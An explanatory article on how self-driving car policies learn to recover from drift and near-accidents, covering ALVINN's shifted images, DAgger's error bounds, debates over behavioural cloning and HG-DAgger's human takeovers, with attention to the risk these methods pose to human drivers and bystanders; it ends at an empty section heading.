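# Teaching self-driving cars to recover from danger without endangering the people who teach them

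## Why good driving is not enough to learn from: the ALVINN van, 1990

In a self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers can write the rules for this by hand, telling the computer to find the painted line, measure how far away it is and turn the wheel by a set amount. Or they can have a computer work out the rules from examples of driving. The second approach produces a *policy*, a learned function that turns what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. A training program adjusts the function's internal numbers, of which there may be thousands or billions, until its outputs come close to the right answers in the examples.

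The easiest way to collect right answers is to record a person driving, which takes no work beyond the driving itself. A computer stores the camera image at each moment along with what the driver did with the controls. This recording is a *demonstration*, and training a policy to copy the driver's action in each situation is *behavioural cloning*.

Suppose a demonstrator drives for an hour and never strays more than 10 cm from the centre of the lane. Every image in the recording shows a well-centred lane, and the matching action is nearly always small. A policy trained on this recording imitates the driver well but not perfectly, and after a few seconds of its driving the car is 40 cm to the left. The recording contains no view of the road from there, so the policy was never trained to steer right in response to that view. It may still do so, but it may also steer straight ahead, in which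 case the car is soon 80 cm to the left, where the view resembles the recording even less.

This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is called *distribution shift*. The drift also compounds, at a rate that a mathematical analysis established in 2011. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, describes the drift into unvisited states as the textbook failure of behavioural cloning. A second hour of equally careful driving would hardly help, since it would contain the same views. A clumsier driver might have provided more useful data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still lists this old problem among the reasons for its method, noting that an expert who makes no mistakes cannot show how to recover from one. The policy lacks *recovery data*, examples that start in a bad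 position and show the actions that lead back to safe driving.

### Two meanings of recovery

Researchers do not always distinguish between two meanings of "recovery". The first is returning from a small drift. The CARLA study proposes a testable definition, in which a car that starts off-centre has recovered if, within five seconds and without a collision, it gets to within half a metre of the lane centre and 5° of the lane's direction, and stays there for a second. On an empty road, nobody is in danger when this manoeuvre begins.

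The other is escape from a *near-accident*, a situation in which a crash follows within seconds unless the car acts correctly. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, or the car ahead has stopped. Skill at lane-keeping carries over rather poorly to these situations. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded images of real streets, directly in the vehicle's path and between half a second and two seconds ahead. They tested six recent driving models, some of which score at the top of ordinary driving benchmarks, and compared each model's plans with and without the obstacle. The plans changed only weakly, and often barely at all. Even in the most favourable combination of model, obstacle and distance, 62% of the plans were unsafe. A short round of extra training on edited scenes taught one of the models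 to brake hard, including in unedited scenes, so it seems to have lacked examples more than capacity.

Some near-accidents are past saving. A *recoverable state* is a situation from which at least one available sequence of actions still avoids a crash, and the simplest such sequence is to brake in a straight line. A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

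d = v² / (2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with firm braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/14, or about 28.6 m. The state is recoverable if the obstacle is 35 m away, but at 25 m braking alone cannot prevent a collision, though a swerve might. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the same car at 10 m/s needs only about 7 m. On packed snow that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs 100 m. These distances are measured from the moment braking begins, so each half-second of hesitation at 20 m/s adds another 10 m.

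Theodoridis and colleagues use a rule of this kind to check whether their models could have avoided a crash, treating it as unavoidable if braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent it. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in their scenes, a car needs 7.7 m to stop. It therefore cannot stop in time for a pedestrian half a second ahead, at 5.6 m, but it can for one a full second ahead, at 11.1 m. Leaving out the unavoidable cases barely changed their results, so physical limits on braking do not explain the models' failures.

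A fuller test has to allow for steering too. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024), a computer searches for any evasive path, given the recorded movements of the surrounding vehicles and the joint limit that tyre friction sets on braking and turning. If the search finds none, the moment is unrecoverable. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama, whose definition *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) quotes, call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that the vehicle will hit something whatever it does next. Once a car is in this state, a teacher has no way of avoiding the crash to demonstrate. The most instructive situations are those just short of it, which are also the ones a person would least like to stage.

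### The human explorer

Somebody or something has to show the policy these situations. One option is to let the learning car find them by trial and error, but on a real road that means letting it make mistakes in a real car. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, rejected that option and instead used what they called a human explorer, a person who drives and makes the mistakes so that the machine doesn't have to. The term can also be used more broadly for anyone who visits situations in the real world so that an agent can learn from them. That can be a demonstrator, a paid data collector, or a *safety driver*, someone a company or laboratory employs to sit in a test vehicle and take over when it errs.

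The exercise endangers the explorer first, and the explorer is usually the only person who has agreed to it in any detail. Next come passengers, such as an engineer in the back seat, and then nearby pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who usually don't know that a lesson is in progress. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, call it impractical to obtain recovery data from real accidents because of the cost of the vehicle and the possible injuries to passengers and pedestrians, so they use simulation instead. Qu and colleagues also use simulation, and they stage failures to brake only while their expert driver, a program, could still stop before the hazard. They note that a proving ground with a safety driver would work as well as a simulator.

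The first well-documented attempt to get around the problem came much earlier, and it involved no simulated accidents or dangerous driving.

### The van that learned in five minutes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The van carried cameras, a laser rangefinder and its own computers. ALVINN's inventor, Dean Pomerleau, described the version discussed here in a 1990 paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*.

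A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before. ALVINN's network was tiny, with just under 5,000 connections. The van's computer reduced the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 inputs. These fed 5 hidden units, which fed 30 output units, each representing a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. To get a steering command, the program found the most active output unit and took the centre of mass of the activity around it, which allowed finer corrections than 30 fixed positions would. The network controlled only the steering, not the brake or accelerator.

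Pomerleau had first trained the network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. Generating the pictures took six hours of computing, and training took another 45 minutes. The network could then follow a 400-metre path through the campus woods at about 3.5 mph. But it could fail on bends sharper than those in the pictures, and a program to generate convincing pictures of multi-lane roads looked prohibitively complicated. So he had a person drive while the network trained on live camera images, with the person's steering as the right answer, a method known as behavioural cloning.

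Pomerleau saw two problems with training the network on a person's driving. The person kept the van in the middle of the road, so the training never showed the network how to recover from straying, and it would eventually stray when driving on its own. He also worried that a long straight stretch near the end of training would overwrite what the network had learned about bends.

He addressed the first problem by altering the camera images instead of moving the van. From each image the software made 14 copies, shifted sideways by a random amount of up to 1.25 m and rotated by up to 6° either way, so that each looked like a photograph from a van that was slightly off-centre or askew. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives the full geometry. If the ground is flat, the software can use the camera's known position above the road to calculate which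 spot on the ground each pixel of the imagined view would show, then find that spot in the real image and copy its brightness.

When the imagined viewpoint moves a metre to the right, a strip along the right-hand edge of the new image shows ground that the camera never recorded. At first the program filled this strip with the nearest available pixels, which smeared the painted edge line sideways. The length of the smear happened to track the correct steering angle closely, so the network learned to steer by it and drove badly on the real road, where there was no smear. Pomerleau then extended the image along the direction of travel, so that lines continued as lines, and the average steering error on 100 test images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2. More generally, a policy can learn to rely on any flaw in invented examples that correlates with the right answer, instead of on the road.

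Each copy also needs its own right answer, because the driver's actual steering would be wrong for a van a metre to the right. The rule is to steer for the point that the driver was steering for. Take the arc the driver was following and find where it leads at a fixed distance l ahead. Then compute the arc that would bring the displaced van to that same point. Pomerleau gives the radius r of the new arc as

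r = (l² + d²) / (2d), with d = cos θ · (d₀ + s + l · tan θ).

Here s is the sideways shift of the copy and θ is its rotation. The term d₀ is how far to the side the driver's own arc would have taken the van over the distance l. It equals r₀ − √(r₀² − l²) if the driver was on an arc of radius r₀, and zero if the driver was going straight. The quantity d is how far the displaced van would miss the target point if it continued straight ahead. For l he used the distance the van covers in two to three seconds.

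Suppose the van moves at 10 m/s, so that l is 25 m, and the driver holds the wheel straight. For a copy that places the van 1 m to the right, d = 1 m and r = 626/2 = 313 m, a gentle left-hand curve. If the copy also points the van 6° further to the right, the radius drops to about 88 m. Pomerleau checked the rule against published measurements of human drivers. At 50 km/h, drivers corrected a 1 m displacement with curves of 511 to 1,194 m radius, and his model gave 594 m.

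He handled the other worry, about long straight stretches, with a buffer of 200 images. Each cycle added one real image and its 14 copies, which replaced 15 older images with similar steering directions, so new images of straight road replaced old ones of straight road and not those of bends. The program then made one training pass over all 200 images and took the next picture. About 50 cycles were enough. On the computers of the day, this took some five minutes, while a person drove the van at about 4 mph over perhaps half a kilometre of road. The program used some 50 real images in all, along with 700 copies that showed the road from places where the van had never been.

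The training data also included the driver's mistakes. In a companion paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau mentions momentary lapses in which the driver steers the wrong way. Since the label of every copy of an image derives from the driver's steering, one lapse spoils fifteen examples. Pomerleau describes a variant of the buffer that discards some images at random so that these errors do not accumulate.

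### How well it worked

After training, the van could drive itself on the same road, and on stretches it had not driven before, at up to 20 mph, the Navlab's top speed. In the runs described in the 1990 paper, it drove up to half a mile on a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, using a separate network for each type of road.

The thesis compares three networks that Pomerleau trained on 150 m of a paved cycle path and tested on another 100 m of it at 4 mph. The network trained only on real images soon went off the right-hand side. The network trained with the shifted and rotated copies as well followed the whole stretch, but its average position was 29 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 63 cm. The network trained with both the copies and the buffer had an average offset of under 3 cm and a standard deviation of 15 cm. To measure such distances,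 he had the van drip water from a tube at the rear axle and measured the wet line by hand before it dried.

This is good evidence that the altered images improved the driving, but weaker evidence that they taught the network to recover. The training stretch ended in a long right-hand bend, and Pomerleau says the first network failed because it had learned to turn right. The altered images made the training data more varied, partly by adding examples of recovery, and the test does not show how much those examples helped.

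He was clear, though, that testing the network properly meant letting it drive. He often compared a network's steering with a person's on stored images, but those images came from competent driving, so the comparison could not show whether the network would get back to the centre after an error. In a trial where the network drives, called a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions change what it meets next, as they do on a road.

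The training exposed the driver to nothing beyond an ordinary drive at walking pace. A random number generator chose the bad positions from which the network learned, within limits that Pomerleau had set by experiment. In his thesis, he narrowed the shifts to 0.6 m and discarded any copy that would require a sharper turn than the network could output, because he considered such cases extreme and unlikely. That was reasonable for a network with four or five hidden units, but it meant the worst positions were the first to be excluded.

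### Swerving on purpose

According to his thesis, Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve during training before he turned to shifting images. The network would then get real examples of a van returning to the middle of the road. He gave this up as impractical. The network should learn only the return, so somebody would have to switch the learning off while the van left the centre and on again while it came back. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances before the network learned anything general, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

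Later researchers found ways around the switch. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the computer disturbs the steering to mimic a gradual drift while an expert drives, and only the expert's correction goes into the training data. In *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), a person steers a simulated car into the opposite lane or onto the pavement, then records the drive back.

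Beck and colleagues trained on bad driving as well as good. They recorded 20 minutes of good driving, 20 minutes of swerving from side to side in a wave, and 20 minutes of moving to the edge of the road, staying there and coming back. A second person, the "backseat driver", then judged each action by turning a steering wheel, moving it left if the car should have steered further left, and turning it more for a worse error. A formula converted these corrections into a score f between −1 and 1. Ordinary cloning penalises the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the recorded one. Here the training program multiplied that penalty by f, so the policy learned to steer more like the good actions and less like the bad ones. The backseat driver did not have to know the exact right angle, which is hard to judge when turning the wheel has no effect on the car.

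Averaged over three training runs of each, the resulting policy stayed on the road more than one and a half times as long as a cloned one before crashing or leaving the road with all four wheels. This comparison measures the effect of the bad examples rather than of the swerving itself, because the cloned policy learned from every action with a positive score, which would have included the return halves of the swerves. The published results include no comparison of either policy with one trained on only the 20 good minutes.

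They recorded all of this in a simulator built with Unity, a video-game engine, because it was all they had access to. They maintain that the method would work just as well in a real car, and that a person can swerve in a controlled way without leaving the road. That may be true on a closed track. But Pomerleau's objection was about traffic, and the study's finding that a human can explore bad states safely doesn't answer it, because nobody in the simulator could have been hurt.

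### What a shifted image cannot show

Pomerleau's method teaches a policy the first kind of recovery, the return from a small drift, at almost no risk to anyone. Later engineers used the idea with better cameras and much larger networks. The way the copies are made prevents the method from extending to near-accidents.

Other cars are the clearest case. The geometry assumes that everything in the picture lies flat on the road, so anything that stands up from the ground comes out skewed. When Pomerleau applied the method to pictures from the laser rangefinder, the trees leaned over, and he had to use the measured distance to each point to set them upright. Even if a car were drawn perfectly, a still picture would not show whether its driver was about to brake. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992) notes that a typical four-minute training run includes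 few passing cars, if any, and that one turning up later could make the steering erratic. A guardrail caused a worse failure in one network that had learned to steer by the grass at the roadside. Where the guardrail hid the grass, the network's error more than doubled, and it would have run off the road if left to itself.

To fix this, Pomerleau added artificial patches to the training images, mostly near the edges, so that the network stopped relying on whatever appeared there. This is sensible for keeping to a lane, but it also amounts to teaching the network to ignore other vehicles. He trained a separate network on laser images to steer around obstacles. A person did have to demonstrate that skill, driving for about five minutes among trees and strategically placed trash cans.

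Speed is missing too. The network's input is a single image, which looks the same at 5 m/s and at 25, and speed affects the formula for the steering label only through the choice of l. Yet the stopping distance shows that speed largely determines whether a state is recoverable, and ALVINN's outputs did not include the brake, the usual way out. Later networks did drive fast, and one covered 21.2 miles of public highway at up to 55 mph while 14 other cars overtook it. For that run, Pomerleau limited the steering to curves of 100 m radius or wider to reduce the danger of a sudden swerve into the next lane. A safety driver sat ready and ended the run when the network could not handle a change in the road's width. Training on altered images had spared the driver any risk, but the test put both the safety driver and the other traffic at risk.

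The method fails when the van skids. The corrected label is calculated by assuming that the van goes where its front wheels point, along an arc to the target. On ice or wet leaves it may not, and the right steering then depends on how the tyres are slipping, which can't be worked out by shifting and rotating the picture. A van sliding sideways can produce exactly the same picture as one rolling normally at a slight angle to the road, but the two need different steering.

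## How small steering errors add up: the DAgger method, 2011

Pomerleau dealt with drift by creating views of the road from beside the lane centre. Twenty years later, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated an upper limit on the harm drift can do to a cloned policy that has no such examples. That limit grows with the square of the length of the drive.

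Treat a drive as a series of T decisions, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). An expert, usually a person, provides the demonstrations. Let ε be the fraction of decisions on which the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving leads to. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

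The proof is short. As long as the policy has matched the expert at every decision, the car is somewhere the expert would also have taken it, and the policy's error rate there is ε. The chance of at least one error in T decisions is therefore at most εT. After an error the car may be anywhere, so the proof uses the maximum cost of 1 for every decision in the drive, or T in total. Multiplying the two bounds, εT and T, gives εT².

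A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes T = 600 decisions in one minute. If it errs once in a thousand decisions (ε = 0.001), the bound is 0.001 × 600² = 360, out of a maximum of 600. If each error counted as one unit and had no further consequences, the expected total would grow only linearly, to 0.001 × 600 = 0.6.

The bound is a worst case. The policy would reach 360 only if it went wrong at the first decision in 60% of drives and then got every later decision in those drives wrong too. If the errors are spread evenly over the minute and the car never recovers from one, the expected number of wrong decisions is about 149. A car that gets back into its lane within a second or two does far better, but training on recordings of a careful driver doesn't ensure that it will get back.

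Errors can also compound without any sideways drift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking was almost always braking a moment earlier, so a policy that takes the previous action as an input can score well by repeating it. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another, and the car keeps braking for no reason.

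### The DAgger loop

Ross and Bagnell's first remedies handed control from the expert to the learner gradually. One of them trained a separate policy for each decision in the drive, which in the example above would mean 600 policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced this with a method that needs only one policy at a time. They presented it at a conference in 2011 under the name DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

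1. The expert drives while a computer records each situation and the expert's action. A training program fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The policy drives. The computer records the situations it reaches, including those that its own errors lead to.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action he or she would have taken. The labels have no effect on the car.
4. The program adds the labelled situations to the data from all earlier rounds.
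5. The program trains a new policy on the whole pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

Because the data accumulate, each new policy has to fit the old situations as well as the latest ones. The policy's own errors determine which bad positions go into the data, so nobody has to think them up in advance the way Pomerleau did when he set the limits on his shifted images. After a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter keeps whichever policy performs best in validation.

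Ross and colleagues tried this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. A person steered with a joystick. The policy, a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image, learned to steer at a fixed speed. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With plain cloning, the number of falls per lap did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

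The researchers also tested DAgger in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so no demonstration started with Mario pressed against one. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck in that position. DAgger collected such positions, and the policy learned to get out of them.

These closed-loop tests are good evidence that training a learner on labels for its own mistakes teaches it to recover. But the learner, like ALVINN, did not control the vehicle's speed.

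### What one wrong action can cost

The theory behind DAgger replaces one factor of T with a quantity called u, the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert makes every decision from then on. If a policy has error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

This follows from comparing a series of drives. In the first, the expert makes all T decisions. In the second, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest. Each later drive hands the policy one more decision, until it makes all T. Handing over a decision adds cost only if the policy errs there, which happens with probability ε on average, and the added cost is at most u. The T changes together therefore add at most uTε to the expected cost.

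For the one-minute drive, the bound is 0.6 if u = 1 and 3 if u = 5. If u is as large as T, the bound is 360 again, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger then no longer improves on cloning.

The two bounds also use different error rates. In the cloning bound, ε is the error rate on situations the expert encounters, while here it is the rate on those the learner encounters, which are more varied and may be harder to get right. A policy that errs on 0.1% of decisions in the first set might err on 5% in the second, and with u = 1 the bound would then be 30. DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof requires a strongly convex training loss,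 which the kart's linear policy had and neural networks generally lack.

How large u is depends on how easy it is to recover. On an empty road, a wrong steering command that lasts a tenth of a second moves the car a few centimetres, and the expert corrects it almost for free. Near an obstacle, the stopping distance decides the matter. Take again the car that needs 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. It covers 2 m in each tenth of a second. Suppose the right action is to brake and the policy holds its speed for one decision too long:

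- With the obstacle 35 m away, the expert takes over at 33 m and stops with more than 4 m to spare. The error costs almost nothing.
- At 30 m, the expert takes over at 28 m, which is too late to stop. One wrong decision has turned a recoverable state into a crash, and u is as large as the cost of the crash.
- At 25 m, where it is already too late to stop, the error raises the speed of impact from about 7 m/s to about 9 m/s. A label that tells the policy to brake can therefore make the collision less severe, but no label can show it how to stop in time.

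Because u is the largest such cost in any situation the policy can reach, one reachable state like the one at 30 m makes u large for the whole drive. DAgger's guarantee is therefore strong for lane-keeping but weak for near-accidents. A policy that drifts will also produce plenty of examples of drifting, but DAgger doesn't make outside dangers, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, much more common.

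### Is plain cloning enough after all?

For over a decade, researchers commonly took the εT² bound to mean that cloning is inherently worse than methods with an expert on call. Foster, Block and Misra challenged this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The older bound starts from an error rate per decision, which can be the same whether the errors are scattered over many drives or concentrated in a few. They instead used the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive. This chance is the same whether the expert or the policy is driving, because the two drives are identical up to the first departure. The bound therefore needs no extra factor of T to account for the shift between the expert's drives and the policy's.

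Ordinary cloning can keep this chance small if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. With n recorded drives and a choice among M candidate policies, the extra cost is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2M/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total cost of a drive. T does not appear separately. If every decision can cost up to 1, then R = T and the growth is linear, which is as good as DAgger's. If the only cost is a single charge of 1 for a crash, R = 1 and the length of the drive does not matter at all. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method with an expert on call can beat this for every class of policies.

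The result assumes that the expert's exact policy is among the candidates and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If no candidate matches the expert, the growth with T can return. The policy must also use the same parameters throughout the drive, as neural networks for driving normally do, or else M grows with T. In the experiments, performance did not get worse as the task got longer for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. It got slightly worse in a simple car-racing game, and clearly worse in a task of closing open brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy. In all four tasks the experts were neural networks and the learners had the same architecture, so a perfect match was always possible.

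A human driver and a camera-based policy match less closely, because the driver can hear a siren or turn to look at something the camera doesn't show. Spencer and colleagues had already sorted imitation problems by this kind of mismatch. In the easy class, the learner can represent the expert, and they advise collecting plenty of data and cloning. When the learner can't represent the expert, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, they propose combining the recorded demonstrations with a simulator. When the expert never visits some of those states, they consider an interactive expert unavoidable. They found that the standard benchmarks for imitation learning all belong to the easy class, so cloning's good scores on them are little evidence of how well it would work for driving.

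Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, raised a different objection, which applies to steering because steering angles are continuous. If the expert steers 3.00° and the policy 3.01°, the policy has done well but hasn't chosen the same action. If every mismatch counts as an error, nearly every decision is wrong, and the 2010 and 2024 guarantees no longer give a useful bound. Measuring the size of the errors instead doesn't solve the problem, because small errors can then grow exponentially.

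Their proof uses two imaginary machines that behave identically wherever the expert goes and differently elsewhere. The feedback that keeps one machine on course throws the other off, but the expert's demonstrations are the same for both, so any smooth policy that imitates the expert well must go wrong on one of them. In their main example, the error grows by at least 5% per decision, up to a ceiling. At that rate, it is about 130 times as large after 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. The error grows even though both machines are stable, meaning the effects of a disturbance die away if nobody touches the controls. In one of their simulations, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its performance in closed-loop tests got worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, likewise warns that low imitation error does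 not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

For stable machines, this result covers only policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. For unstable machines, no method that learns from the expert's data alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. This assumes that the learner does not know how the machine responds to its controls, and engineers know a good deal about how a car responds, at least on a dry road. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

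*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to keep small errors from adding up without repeatedly asking an expert for help. For stable machines, the policy can commit to several actions at a time, which prevents it from reacting to its own small errors. In traffic, this would also delay its response to other hazards. A car at 20 m/s that commits to eight actions at ten a second travels 16 m before it responds to anything new. The other way is to add random noise to the controls while the expert drives, much as the 2017 study of conditional imitation learning did with its artificial steering drift. In tests on simulated robots, adding noise did about as well as DAgger or better. On a public road, though, it would mean deliberately disturbing the steering of a car with a person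 inside.

The expert's own mistakes matter as well. Pomerleau worried about drivers who briefly steer the wrong way, and Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse an expert who acts at random on a fraction of decisions. Block co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 challenge. To match what the expert would do without these lapses, cloning can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If 1% of decisions are lapses, they multiply the number needed for the one-minute drive by about 400. When the expert labels the learner's own situations, the number grows only polynomially. The experiments are on arithmetic and language models, so only the mathematics supports applying the result to driving.

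On balance, the case for cloning alone is weak for human driving, because drivers use continuous controls, have occasional lapses and rely on information that the cameras miss. The theory gives good reason to collect data away from the expert's usual path, but less reason to insist on using DAgger to do so.

### An unfinished policy at the wheel

When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. Nothing does this for a real car, which must go wherever the policy takes it in step 2 of the loop. The early rounds are the most dangerous, because a policy with little training data makes the most mistakes. Those mistakes endanger the passengers and everyone nearby, and the expert's labels do not prevent them.

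Spencer and colleagues describe labelling as a demanding task because a person must produce quick control commands without being in control. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. With the wheel disconnected, as it was for Beck and colleagues' backseat driver, the driver can't see the effect of their steering and correct it. The expert could take more time by labelling a recording afterwards, but the car would still have to make the drive first.

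DAgger includes an option to share control. In each round the expert can make a randomly chosen fraction of the decisions, and this fraction shrinks as training goes on. In the Mario game, halving it every round worked slightly better than giving the policy full control from the second round. In a car, sharing control would reduce the number of errors, but who acts is chosen at random, regardless of danger. The policy could be driving 30 m from a stopped car, where one late decision causes a crash, while the expert records the correct action instead of braking. The natural change is to let the expert take the wheel in that situation.

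## A human ready to take the wheel: HG-DAgger on a test car, 2018

In DAgger, chance or a fixed schedule determines whether the policy or the expert steers at a given moment. In *HG-DAgger* (short for "human-gated DAgger"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the expert decide. The policy drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take control (a *takeover*), drive the car back to safety and return control to the policy.

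The computer adds to the training data only the human's driving between taking the wheel and handing it back. Each recording therefore starts in a bad position that the policy drove into and ends in a good one. This avoids Pomerleau's problem of switching the learning off and on during a swerve, because the policy does the swerving and recording starts only when the human takes the wheel. The rest of the loop works as in DAgger.

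Kelly and colleagues expected better labels from a driver who has full control for the whole recovery. When DAgger shares control at random, the driver's steering takes effect at one moment and not the next, which feels like a lag. They point to a known problem in aviation, where pilots can overcorrect and set an aircraft oscillating. But HG-DAgger gives the policy no labels for situations in which the human does not intervene, so DAgger's bound, which assumes labels from everywhere the learner goes, does not apply.

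### Measuring the policy's doubt

The policy in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same task. Where the training data are plentiful, the networks give similar commands. In unfamiliar situations they tend to disagree. If v₁ is the variance of their steering commands and v₂ the variance of their speed commands, the policy's "doubt" is

d = √(v₁² + v₂²).

The computer logs the doubt at every takeover. The risk threshold is the average of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it would be the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues use the later entries because they come from policies that most resemble the finished one.

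To check the threshold, they started a simulated car close to obstacles at 4 to 5 m/s, with doubt below the threshold in some runs and above it in others. The finished policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from the low-doubt starts, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from the high-doubt starts. They did not use the threshold in training or driving, but suggest that a future system could hand control to a more cautious program whenever doubt exceeds it.

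Doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which is not quite the same as how dangerous it is. The two tend to go together because careful drivers avoid dangerous places, so the data leaves them out. But the networks in an ensemble can all choose the same wrong action. The threshold also depends on when the supervisor takes over, since a late takeover records the doubt from a later and probably less familiar situation.

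### A real car among imaginary ones

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The cars stood about 30 m apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers instead of a camera image: the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Unlike ALVINN and the kart policy, it controlled speed as well as steering.

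All three methods began with the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labelled moments of human driving. Each then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger received fewer in the last round because the human seldom had to take over by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger's rates of collision and road departure fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had begun to make the human's labels worse.

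The researchers then trained and tested policies on a real car, an MG GS, with a simulated road and simulated obstacles. One person could see the simulated cars and drove with a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout. Over five arrangements of obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Judging by the published rates, the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre.

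The difference between one collision and none in a kilometre could easily be luck, and Kelly and colleagues say that the small amount of data limits statistical significance. The six road departures are better evidence that takeovers improve on cloning. The people involved were well protected. Hitting a parked car did no damage, although the testers had to stop some runs when real pedestrians or vehicles entered the area.

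### How long can the human wait?

In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Their own task was easier in this respect, because a car 30 m from an obstacle and travelling at 5 m/s has 5.6 seconds before it must brake, if it can brake at 7 m/s².

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead needs 28.6 m to stop, so the driver must start braking within 31.4 m, or 1.57 seconds. An alert driver needs roughly that long to notice a hazard and get a foot on the brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds starts braking with 30 m left and stops just over a metre short of the obstacle.

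A supervisor has a harder job, because they must also judge whether the policy is about to brake by itself. If the supervisor waits half a second to see whether it does, and then takes the same 1.5 seconds to react, only 20 m is left when the braking starts, and the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

The moment at which the human's braking takes effect also determines what the policy can learn from it:

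| Distance to the obstacle when braking begins | Time left before braking at 7 m/s² must begin | Steady braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.57 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0.82 s | 4.4 m/s² |
| 35 m | 0.32 s | 5.7 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0.07 s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 25 m | none | 8 m/s², more than the car can manage |

If the human brakes gently from 60 m, the car has slowed to 14 m/s by the time it is 30 m from the obstacle, so the recording contains no example of a car at that distance travelling at 20 m/s. A policy that learns to brake at 60 m will seldom cause that situation itself, but another road user still can. A takeover at 30 m would show the policy what to do, but with only 0.07 seconds to spare. Later takeovers therefore teach the policy more about the most dangerous situations, but put people at greater risk of a crash.

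Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) argue in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that takeovers let a learner visit riskier situations than demonstrations would contain, and then show it how to recover. They trained a policy to land a drone on a small platform. Demonstrations followed by takeovers produced better landings than demonstrations alone for the same amount of human interaction, and needed 32% less data on average. But the drone was simulated, so a late takeover could not hurt anybody. In a car on a road, the supervisor's reaction time limits how far into danger the learner can go.

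### Letting a program decide

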